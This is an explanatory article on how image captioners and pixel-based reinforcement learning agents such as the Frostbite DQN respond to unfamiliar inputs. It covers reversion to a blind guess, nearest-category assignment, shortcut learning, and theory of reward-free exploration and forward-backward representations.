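# Learning from pixels with little or no reward: how trained agents and captioning systems respond to unfamiliar inputs

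## The question, and two early examples

Many machine-learning systems take images as input. A captioning system turns a photograph into a sentence, and a game-playing agent turns video game frames into joystick moves. In both cases a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, learns the conversion from examples or practice. Engineers usually test the network on more images of the kind it was trained on. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution generalisation study whether its output fits an unfamiliar kind of image or repeats something that was common in training and no longer fits. A further question is whether a network that learned with little or no reward does better or worse at this.

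### Three captions

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example. It shows three photographs, at least two of them from news organisations, with captions produced by a network. The first caption was "a man riding a motorcycle on a beach", the second described an airplane parked at an airport, and the third was "a group of people standing on top of a beach".

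Each sentence would suit many ordinary snapshots. Lake and colleagues gave these sentences as examples of revealing errors. They argue that such a network often names the main objects correctly but misses the physical forces, the people's mental states, and what is causing what.

The network came from work that Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei published in 2015. In systems of this type, one network condenses the image into a list of numbers, and a second network writes the caption one word at a time, choosing each word based on those numbers and the words already written. Training raises the probability of the sentences that people wrote for the training images. Scientific American's *See-and-Tell AI Machine Can Describe Objects It Observes* describes a comparable system that trained on more than 120,000 captioned images and also needed information about which words tend to occur together.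 A caption therefore depends on both the picture and the habits of caption writers, and those habits can account for much of a fluent sentence.

The third caption is oddly phrased, since people do not normally stand "on top of" a beach. A demonstration page at the University of Toronto shows that a different captioning network described a beach photograph as "a couple of people standing on top of a beach". Two networks are a small sample, but the shared oddity seems more likely to come from the captions they learned from, or from the way such networks join common phrases, than from anything in the photographs. A fallback is an output that reflects what was common in training rather than what the current input shows.

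Three hand-picked pictures cannot give an error rate. The *Report of 2017 NSF Workshop on Multimedia Challenges, Opportunities and Research Roadmaps* (2019), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, gives some figures for captioning at that time. On the standard test collection, automatic measures of word overlap showed machine captions to be as close to human captions as human captions are to each other. Human judges, however, rated only 27% of machine captions as good as a human one or better. The report adds that the systems did poorly on objects and activities that were scarce in their training data. Word-overlap measures probably score stock phrases too highly, which would explain part of the gap between the two results. Vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, have since replaced these networks.

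### An agent that played Frostbite

Lake and colleagues' second example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player steers Frostbite Bailey across drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, and landing on a blue floe adds nothing. Birds get in the way, and later levels add fish, which earn extra points, and deadly crabs, clams and bears. Bailey must reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

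The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015, learned 49 Atari games from only the frames and the score, with a new network for each game. It matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10% of the professional's result after 200 million frames of play, or about 924 hours, while the professional had about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score by reusing stored experience more effectively, and the better one also shared weights more efficiently. Both still learned slowly. The 83% variant scored below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and about 46% after 231 hours.

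For comparison, two of the four scientists watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the professional averaged 4,335. The test was informal and compares single good sessions with an average over 30, but the difference in practice time is so large that these flaws hardly matter.

The percentages depend on how a test game begins. The 83% and 96% come from a measure called "human starts". A later version of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) explains that this measure is meant to stop a network from scoring well by memorising one long run of successful moves from a single starting point. Under a less demanding measure, the 96% variant scores 172%. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differ, but it hints at the problem, since the rules and graphics are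 the same in both tests and a change in where play begins goes with a much lower score.

Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colour or appearance of the objects, or the goal, would have "devastating consequences on performance" unless the network was retrained. They listed eleven alternative goals that a person could adopt immediately, including getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, and touching every floe exactly once. They did not test their prediction, but other researchers have since tested agents in altered Atari games.

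One reviewer objected that the comparison with people was unfair. A person comes to Frostbite after years of other games and ordinary life, while the DQN starts from nothing, so the two are solving different tasks. The four scientists agreed, and replied that their point was that machines should face the kind of task that people face. The objection also implies, though they did not say so, that how unfamiliar an input is depends on what the learner has met before. Orange ice may be new to the DQN but ordinary to a person who has seen many games with odd colours.

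### How an agent learns from pixels

Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal description. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$, which in Frostbite is everything the game program keeps track of. The agent receives an observation, here the pixels on the screen, and picks an action $a$, a move of the joystick. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ returns a number, here the points gained. The transition function $T$ describes the game's dynamics, or how it changes in response to actions.

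The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The DQN learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ on screen $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, the learning rule compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The network starts out playing randomly and becomes competent after millions of frames of training.

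The DQN uses the score as a reward only during training. After that, it chooses its moves from the pixels using fixed weights. The method requires the network to produce good estimates for the screens that come up in training, but not to represent ice, birds or igloos as separate things.

### Little reward, and three kinds of none

Frostbite has a dense reward because every white floe earns points, which give the agent steady feedback that it is on the right track. Lake and colleagues observe that without those points, the agent would have to move at random until it happened to finish an igloo. A reward that rare is called sparse. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, at which people far outperformed the DQN agents of the time.

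Reward-free learning drops the task score altogether, but researchers use the phrase for at least three different procedures.

In exploration, the agent roams the environment and the training program gives it a bonus for reaching something new. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) gathered training data this way for its tests of changed dynamics, running an exploration method called RND for five million learning steps in each environment. RND gives a larger bonus for observations that a helper network predicts badly. The agent therefore learns to maximise this bonus rather than a score for any particular task.

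A network can learn to predict what comes next, such as the next frame given the current frame and the chosen action. The result is a world model, which an agent can use to try out a plan before acting.

In imitation, a network learns by copying demonstrations. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* discusses an algorithm called Actor-mimic, which trained one network to copy expert networks on 13 Atari games, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. Those experts had learned from the game score, so the method still relied on reward indirectly. Captioning networks also learn by imitation, since they copy sentences that people wrote.

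A good result for an agent that learns by exploring is weak evidence about one that learns by imitation, and vice versa. An exploring agent may encounter situations that no demonstrator would have visited, while an imitator learns only from what the demonstrator happened to do.

### Four ways to change a scene

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training data came from, together with how often each occurs. A query is an input given to the system after training, such as a photograph to caption or a frame to act on. A query is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. A query can be new without being OOD. In a standard test on Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program, agents train on 200 levels and then play levels drawn from the full range. Most of those levels are new to the agents, but they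 come from the same generator.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) queries differ in what has changed since training, and one Frostbite scene can illustrate four cases. Suppose a DQN has trained on every level of the game. Bailey stands on a white floe in the opening level, with wide gaps of water on either side, a bird approaching and a half-built igloo at the top right.

Repainting the white floes orange and the blue ones green changes only their appearance. Every jump works as before, but a policy that depends on white pixels loses its cue. *Reward as Observation* (2026) tested a similar colour swap, on other tasks, with policies that receive only rewards and past actions, and no image. Their results were almost the same before and after. This had to happen because the colours never reach those policies, but it makes a useful control. The underlying task is unchanged, so if an agent that reads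 pixels does worse after such a swap, the cause is the change in pixels.

If we restore the original colours and add a polar bear from the later levels, the network faces a new combination of familiar parts. It has trained on bears and on widely spaced floes, but never on the two together. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned the basics of stacking blocks and must then stack them in a new arrangement.

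If the bear is removed from Frostbite and every floe sinks a second after Bailey lands on it, the dynamics change but the opening frame is still identical to one from training. The agent can detect the change only from what happens after a jump, and a policy without memory cannot use that information on the next floe.

In the last case, the game is the original one and only the goal changes. For example, Bailey might now have to touch every floe exactly once. The DQN has no input for receiving a new goal, so it will keep building igloos, perhaps very well. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "task generalisation" for success under a changed reward function and "dynamics generalisation" for success under changed dynamics.

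*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides shifts differently, tracing each to one or more of five components: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the way the policy's choices are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. The orange floes alter the observation mechanism, and the bear alters the starting state. The only component that none of the four scenes alters is the way the policy's choices are carried out, which a sticking joystick would change. The paper also notes that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under others. The list is shorter for a captioning system because a single photograph has no dynamics to change.

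### Why there is no single yes or no

The question "Does it generalise?" is therefore incomplete. Kirk and colleagues describe generalisation to new environments as a class of problems, and they doubt that any method can improve it in every setting, because a gain in some could be a loss in others. In Frostbite, for example, an agent that had learned to ignore colour would pass the test with orange floes but could not tell a white floe from a blue one, which it needs to do to play the game.

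The size of a change matters as well as its kind. Kirk and colleagues cite work in which trained policies did badly on slightly adjusted levels, and often failed when only the random seed that sets up the game was new. Yet some networks do cope with modest changes. PhysNet, which Lake and colleagues discuss, learned from simulated images to judge whether a tower of blocks would fall. After training on towers of two and three cubes, it could judge towers of four, and it did as well as people on simple photographs of real towers. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes for that one judgement, and its success with four cubes is little evidence that it could handle forty.

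The answer also depends on whether the system may learn more before it is scored. A zero-shot test forbids any training in the new environment and any data from it, though a policy with a memory may still adjust as it plays if its weights stay fixed. Other tests allow practice. After learning 13 games by imitation, Actor-mimic could reach scores on a new game in one or two million frames that might take a DQN trained from scratch four or five million. One or two million frames is still roughly five to nine hours of play, and a zero-shot test would score the network before any of that play.

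Researchers often report the result as a generalisation gap, the difference between a system's scores on its training cases and on held-out ones. This gap can be misleading because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, the held-out cases may be easier or harder than the training cases, and a system performing at chance on both has a gap of zero.

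## Theory: why a network gives a familiar answer to an unfamiliar input

Researchers have three main explanations for fallbacks like the stock captions above. In reversion, the signal from an unfamiliar image fades inside the network, so the network gives the answer that suits the training data best on average. In nearest-category assignment, the network gives the image the label of the familiar images it most resembles. In shortcut learning, the network had learned a different rule from the intended one, and the unfamiliar image exposes the difference.

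### Reversion to the best blind guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often drift towards one fixed value as its inputs become less like the training data. That value is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output with the lowest average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

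$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger for worse outputs. The formula does not include the image, so the optimal constant solution is the best guess possible without seeing the image.

A classifier might be trained on photographs of animals, 70% of them dogs, 20% cats and 10% horses. It outputs a probability for each animal, and its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct animal. If it always output 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% horse, its average loss would be 0.80, compared with 1.10 for equal thirds and 1.40 for 98% dog and 1% for each of the others. The best output that ignores the photograph therefore matches the label frequencies.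 If the classifier fully reverted to this output on unfamiliar photographs, it would give them all these same probabilities, and if it had to pick one label, it would always pick "dog".

The best guess a network can make without using its input depends on the loss it was trained with. For squared error, that guess is the average of the training labels. Given an unfamiliar input, a network that predicts a person's age along with a margin of uncertainty should revert to the average age in the training data and a wide margin.

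Rewards can turn the same reversion into caution. Kang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and gave a system +1 for a correct label, -4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network predicted the reward for each possible response, and the system chose the response with the highest prediction. A blind guess at any class is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(+1) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-4) = -3.5,$$

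which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data. Across four datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor pulled further ahead as the images became stranger. Under these rewards the animal classifier's blind guess of "dog" would be worth 0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5, so it should abstain too.

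These experiments cover single decisions. Kang and colleagues left to future work agents that act over many steps, including those that learn by imitation or by the DQN's method. They did not test captioning either. A captioning network that loses the image's signal still has the words it has already written, so by the same reasoning it should produce a fluent stock sentence.

### How the signal could fade

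A network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $\phi$, called features, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, called biases. It then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Only the product $W\phi$ carries information about the image, since the biases are the same for every image.

Training makes $W$ respond strongly to the combinations of features that training images produce, and unfamiliar images tend to match those combinations less well. Suppose $W$ responds only to the first of two features. A familiar image with features (10, 0) passes on a signal of 10. An unfamiliar image with features (6, 8) has the same overall strength but passes on only 6. If four successive layers each lose 40% this way, 13% of the signal remains. The biases do not shrink, so they account for a growing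 share of the output.

This explains reversion only if the biases alone produce the optimal constant solution, which is the best guess possible without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the signal to zero at a late layer, and the output was close to that solution. They also measured the signal in the later layers of a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. It shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. They saw the same trend when they tested a network trained on ImageNet photographs with sketches and artistic renditions.

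The evidence for reversion itself is broader, covering eight datasets, three losses and two families of architecture. For each test set, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, and used the classifier's success as a measure of unfamiliarity. Outputs moved closer to the blind guess as this measure rose. Networks that predicted a margin of uncertainty predicted wider margins on stranger inputs, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller. The support is uneven, though, because all the image networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, appear only in a test on Amazon reviews, and for the unfamiliar reviews the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified.

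Adversarial images, which have small changes calculated to fool the network, are an exception. On adversarial digits, the signal was stronger than normal and the outputs moved away from the blind guess, perhaps because the changes align the image with the weights.

The proof covers a much narrower case than the experiments. It assumes ReLU networks with two classes, a particular loss, infinitely small training steps and no biases except one at the end. In deep and wide networks of this kind, training leads to weight matrices that each respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little component along that direction at any layer, the final signal is small. The proof does not establish that this happens for unfamiliar inputs, which remains a hypothesis. The final bias depends only on the training examples that the network finds hardest to separate, so it matches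 the blind guess only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

A later experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), reported in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it deliberately changed the fallback. They gave the language model Llama 2 7B extra training on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the same split. When the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, so were the model's guesses. For a model with broad earlier training, the fallback was therefore the best blind guess for the unfamiliar examples in its last round of training, rather than for all its data. Rewards also affected whether the model guessed.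 If a right answer scores +2 and a wrong one -3, a blind guess among four options averages -1.75 points. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored -3, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

### Later evidence on the fading signal

Theory from 2025 and 2026 is divided on whether the signal fades. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, support the idea for networks late in training, when the features of all images in a class have gathered around one point. They count a class as unfamiliar if its average features lie at right angles to the directions that separate the familiar classes. Most training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They proved that the average features of an unfamiliar class are then multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the size of the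 training steps and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 37% would remain after 20,000 steps. But this shrinkage happens over training time, not from layer to layer, and only the average has to vanish, so individual unfamiliar images can still produce strong features.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 ImageNet models and found that the supposed rule, that unfamiliar images produce smaller features, "does not hold generally". They attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks and very long training. Single-colour images did often produce small features, probably because they contain so little variation.

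Some layers even amplify unfamiliar inputs. *TAPIOCA* (2026) compares how much one layer of a language model enlarges different inputs. The median factor was 1.22 for inputs close to the familiar kind and 8.49 for very unfamiliar ones. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that amplification can also come from normalisation layers, which rescale the features and are standard in modern networks. In the worst case, the gap between two nearly identical inputs grows exponentially with depth, even if the weights never enlarge anything. The proof uses specially chosen weights, and Kang and colleagues saw the signal fade in trained networks with normalisation too. But in tests on three image collections, random pixel noise reduced accuracy and confidence far more than equally strong noise that followed the image's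 own patterns.

Reversion predicts lower confidence, even where the signal grows as it passes through the network. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drift towards a blind guess than for the fading signal that is supposed to cause it.

### Outputs that run away

An older result seems to contradict reversion. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always very confident far from their training data. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its scores keep growing linearly as an input moves farther out in the outermost piece. Suppose a classifier scores "dog" at 2 and "cat" at 1, which gives a 73% probability of a dog. If both scores grow tenfold, the probability becomes 99.995%.

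Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that both results are correct under different conditions. Their example of a runaway output is a network that learns $x^2$ from values of $x$ between -3 and 3. Past 3 it continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so at $x = 6$ it gives roughly 27 instead of 36. They expect this behaviour when the input has few dimensions and the output is unbounded, and reversion when the input has many dimensions, as images do, and normalisation or a conversion to probabilities keeps the numbers bounded.

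The point about probabilities is weak, since 99.995% is within bounds but far from a blind guess. A more plausible reason is that images cannot get arbitrarily far from the training data, because no pixel can be brighter than white. This is still not a complete answer, since Hein and colleagues thought it worth developing a training method to reduce confidence on images far from the data.

### Assignment to the nearest familiar category

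If reversion were complete, all very strange images would get the same output. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for a pattern that differs from image to image in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020). They trained networks on every class but one, for example on handwritten digits without 9s, and tested them on the missing class. For each test image, they found the training image with the most similar pixels and checked whether the network had chosen its label. They call the share of matches nearest-category generalisation.

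| Training images | Expected by chance | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11% | 49% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 groups | 5% | 18% | 29% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Robust training teaches a network to give the same label to slightly altered copies of a training image. It usually raised the match rate, even though images of the missing class were much further from the training images than the altered copies were.

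All 80 networks in this comparison matched more often than chance. Networks also matched more often than chance on all 255 sets of familiar classes with noise, blur, snow effects or other damage. But the tendency is weak for photographs. On CIFAR-10, about three quarters of the labels from ordinary networks did not match. The tendency also depends on which class is missing. Ordinary networks matched on 76% of missing 4s, which can look like 9s, but on only 27% of missing 1s.

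The match rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 82% when Yang and colleagues replaced the pixels with features from another trained network. Such features already group the images by class, which makes the increase less impressive.

*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) describes a similar process on a smaller scale, in networks that restore damaged images. It derives a formula that rebuilds an image from small patches of the training images. For a network trained on faces, the formula closely predicted the output on other kinds of picture, especially under heavy noise. If classifiers and captioning systems work in a similar way, they may give a familiar answer to a picture that is unfamiliar as a whole because its parts are familiar.

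*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) suggests a possible link between resemblance and reversion. It describes a network's prediction as a sum of contributions from the training examples, where examples more similar to the input contribute more. If the input resembles none of them, the contributions are weak or ambiguous. In one test, a network that had learned handwritten digits did fairly well on printed 0s to 5s and 8s but poorly on 6s, 7s and 9s.

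### Shortcut learning

A network can also give a wrong answer to an unfamiliar image while perfectly applying the rule it learned. This can happen when the rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

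At least three rules fit these pictures. The network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Any of these rules would pass a test on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, accuracy fell to random guessing, so the network must have learned position. The network's design matters as well as the data, because a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut.

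Their medical example is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Game-playing agents can also learn shortcuts, as later tests with Pong and CoinRun illustrate.

More data of the same kind cannot determine which rule is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and a polynomial that approximates it. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two differ by less than 0.01, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper proves that for any limited range of training data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes within the range and differ arbitrarily outside it.

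In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, three of the researchers behind the star-and-moon example wrote that there is "no reason to expect" a network to prefer shape to position or the reverse. Later theory gives a reason for some preferences. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied inputs that are long lists of +1s and -1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in almost every training example.

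A two-layer ReLU network provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut handles most examples comfortably, the loss drives only small updates, and the network hardly learns the true rule. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

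The proof requires that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the lists grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, while a separate part of it keeps the shortcut. Keeping that share constant may therefore matter more than the total amount of data.

Networks do not always learn the simplest-looking cue fastest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it is more strongly correlated with the correct label. But in a test on bird photographs, a network without pretraining at first learned the correct label faster than it learned whether the background was water.

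### Where the explanations disagree

Suppose that in the animal classifier's training photographs every horse stood on grass and most of the dogs were indoors, and the classifier is then given a photograph of a zebra on a sofa. If it reverts to its blind guess, it will answer "dog" with a probability of about 70%. If it assigns the zebra to the nearest category, it will probably answer "horse". If it uses a shortcut based on the background, it will answer "dog" with near certainty. Moving the zebra onto grass would change the shortcut's answer to "horse" but would not change the blind guess.

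The size of the change should also matter. Yang and colleagues found that matches with the nearest training image became rarer as photographs got further from the training data, though they saw no clear trend for handwritten digits. Kang and colleagues found that outputs approached the blind guess as inputs became stranger. Together, these results suggest that networks tend to treat a mildly unfamiliar image like the most similar training images, and revert to the blind guess when the change is extreme. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, an explicitly speculative forum comment, similarly suggests that a model reverts when it can extract no useful information, and mixes the closest familiar behaviours when familiar features appear in a new combination.

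This picture is tentative because the two groups used different networks and different measures of distance. Both findings can also be true of the same image, since Yang and colleagues looked only at the top label, while Kang and colleagues looked at the whole output. On CIFAR-10, a network could give the nearest class a probability of 13% and each of the others a little under 10%. Its top label would match the nearest class, even though its output was close to a blind guess of 10% for every class. Unequal classes would make a better test. If the training set had seven times as many dogs as horses, the blind guess would favor "dog", and a faint resemblance to a horse should not be enough to change the top label to "horse".

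Proofs are of limited help with mild changes because they often cover only extreme ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) proved in *When to Trust a PFN* that their method for spotting unreliable predictions on tabular data works when the change is severe enough. The theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they checked it, although the mechanism behind it was visible on nine.

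When a network relies on a shortcut, its answer depends on which cue has changed and may hardly depend on the size of the change. The star-and-moon example cannot distinguish a shortcut from nearest-category assignment, because a moon in a star's usual corner also shares more pixels with the training stars than with the training moons. The hospital token is a better example because it takes up a tiny part of the X-ray. Adding or removing it should barely affect which training image is nearest, but could change the answer of a network that relies on it. Error rates can also distinguish a shortcut from reversion. With two equally common classes, a blind guess is right half the time, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar's network was wrong almost every time its shortcut failed.

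In one of the exceptions that Kang and colleagues report, a shortcut seems to override reversion. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces. When they blurred the faces, its estimates moved towards the blind guess, as expected. When they added scattered specks of noise, the estimates moved away from the blind guess, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

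## Theory: what learning without reward guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

The explanations so far concern single outputs, such as a label or an age estimate. An agent makes a long series of choices, and each one affects what it meets next. When an agent learns by exploring without a task score, theory offers a strong guarantee for new goals but not for new dynamics. The guarantee is also of little direct use to an agent that works from pixels.

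### Exploring first and naming the reward later

Suppose a cleaning robot explores a building for a week before its owners decide what it should do there. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration is enough to prepare for any task the owners might choose.

In their setting, the agent first plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, with no reward. It then loses access to the environment, and someone names a reward function $r$ worth between 0 and 1 at each step. Using only its records, the agent must compute a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

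$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_1;r)-V^{\pi}(s_1;r)\right]\le\epsilon.$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s_1;r)$ is the total reward to expect from the starting state $s_1$, $V^*$ is the highest total that any policy could expect, and $\epsilon$ is the shortfall the owners will accept. For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-p$, and that the number of episodes it needs is at most

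$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right],$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is the logarithm of $SAH/(p\epsilon)$. The same records serve for every reward function, including one that somebody chose after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones.

The algorithm gets this coverage by creating its own rewards. For each state and time step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns policies for getting there. The agent then collects its records by picking among all these policies at random, and uses the records to estimate the transition probabilities. It can ignore states that even the best policy almost never reaches, such as once in a million episodes, because rewards there hardly affect the average.

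Any algorithm that explores without knowing the reward needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, compared with $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ when it knows the reward from the start. In a 10-by-10 grid, which has 100 states, preparing for every task therefore takes roughly 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later algorithms whose bounds depend less on $H$ but still grow with the square of $S$, so the guarantee is nearly useless for a video game, where almost every frame could count as a separate state.

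The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, because the agent plans with the transition probabilities it estimated while exploring. Of the four altered Frostbite scenes, the guarantee covers only the one with a new goal. The reward must also depend only on the current state and action, so the goal of touching every floe exactly once is covered only if the state records which floes Bailey has touched. If the floes start to sink, the estimated probabilities no longer hold. Orange floes and a bear in the opening level create states that the agent never visited.

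### From a reward to a policy without planning

Planning from scratch for each new reward takes time. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) studies methods that skip this step. After reward-free training, the agent receives a reward function and must act well without further learning or planning. Researchers often call a network that can do this a behavioural foundation model. A prominent design uses forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021.

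FB starts from the successor measure,

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s')=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_{t+1}=s'\mid s,a,\pi).$$

This is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, with later visits counting for less. Its definition doesn't involve reward. To get the value of an action for a given reward function, we multiply the expected visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results.

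Storing $M$ for every policy would be impossible, so FB compresses it with two networks. The backward map $B(s')$ describes a state as a destination, using a list of $d$ numbers. The forward map $F(s,a,z)$ uses another $d$ numbers to describe where action $a$ leads from state $s$ under the policy $\pi_z$. The task vector $z$, also $d$ numbers long, selects the policy. Training adjusts the two maps so that

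$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from $s'$. The learning rule resembles the DQN's, with visits in place of points. The visits expected now should equal the visit made on the next step, if there is one, plus $\gamma$ times the visits expected from there. The training program keeps drawing new values of $z$, so $F$ learns about many policies.

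When someone names a reward, the program turns it into a task vector by averaging $B$ over the data, weighted by reward:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right].$$

The value of an action is then $Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward, because a policy that always takes the highest-valued action under its own true value function is optimal.

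A grid of three cells in a row shows the arithmetic. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into the outer wall. We set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and assume the training data cover the cells evenly. With $d=3$, we can let $B(s')$ be the vector with 3 in the position of cell $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $F$ lists the expected visits to cells 1, 2 and 3, and $z_r$ lists their rewards.

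Suppose cell 3 is worth 1, so $z_r=(0,0,1)$, and the agent is in cell 2. If it moves right, it can stay in cell 3 from then on, so $F=(0,0,2)$ and the value is 2. If it moves left, it passes through cell 1 and cell 2 before reaching cell 3 on the third move, so $F=(1,0.5,0.5)$ and the value is only 0.5. The agent therefore moves right. If the reward moves to cell 1, $z_r$ becomes $(1,0,0)$. Without any further learning, this changes the weights and selects a policy that heads left, so moving left is now worth 2 and moving right 0.5.

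Touati and colleagues tested FB on 13 simulated control tasks. With good exploration data, it scored about 85% as high as agents trained on the same data with the task's rewards included. This is strong evidence that one round of reward-free training can serve many goals, though the environment was the same in training and testing.

### Goals that the task vector misses

In the three-cell grid, $B$ was large enough to give every cell its own description. If a smaller $B$ gave cells 1 and 3 the same description, a reward in either cell would produce the same $z_r$ and the same move from cell 2. That move would be wrong for one of the two rewards.

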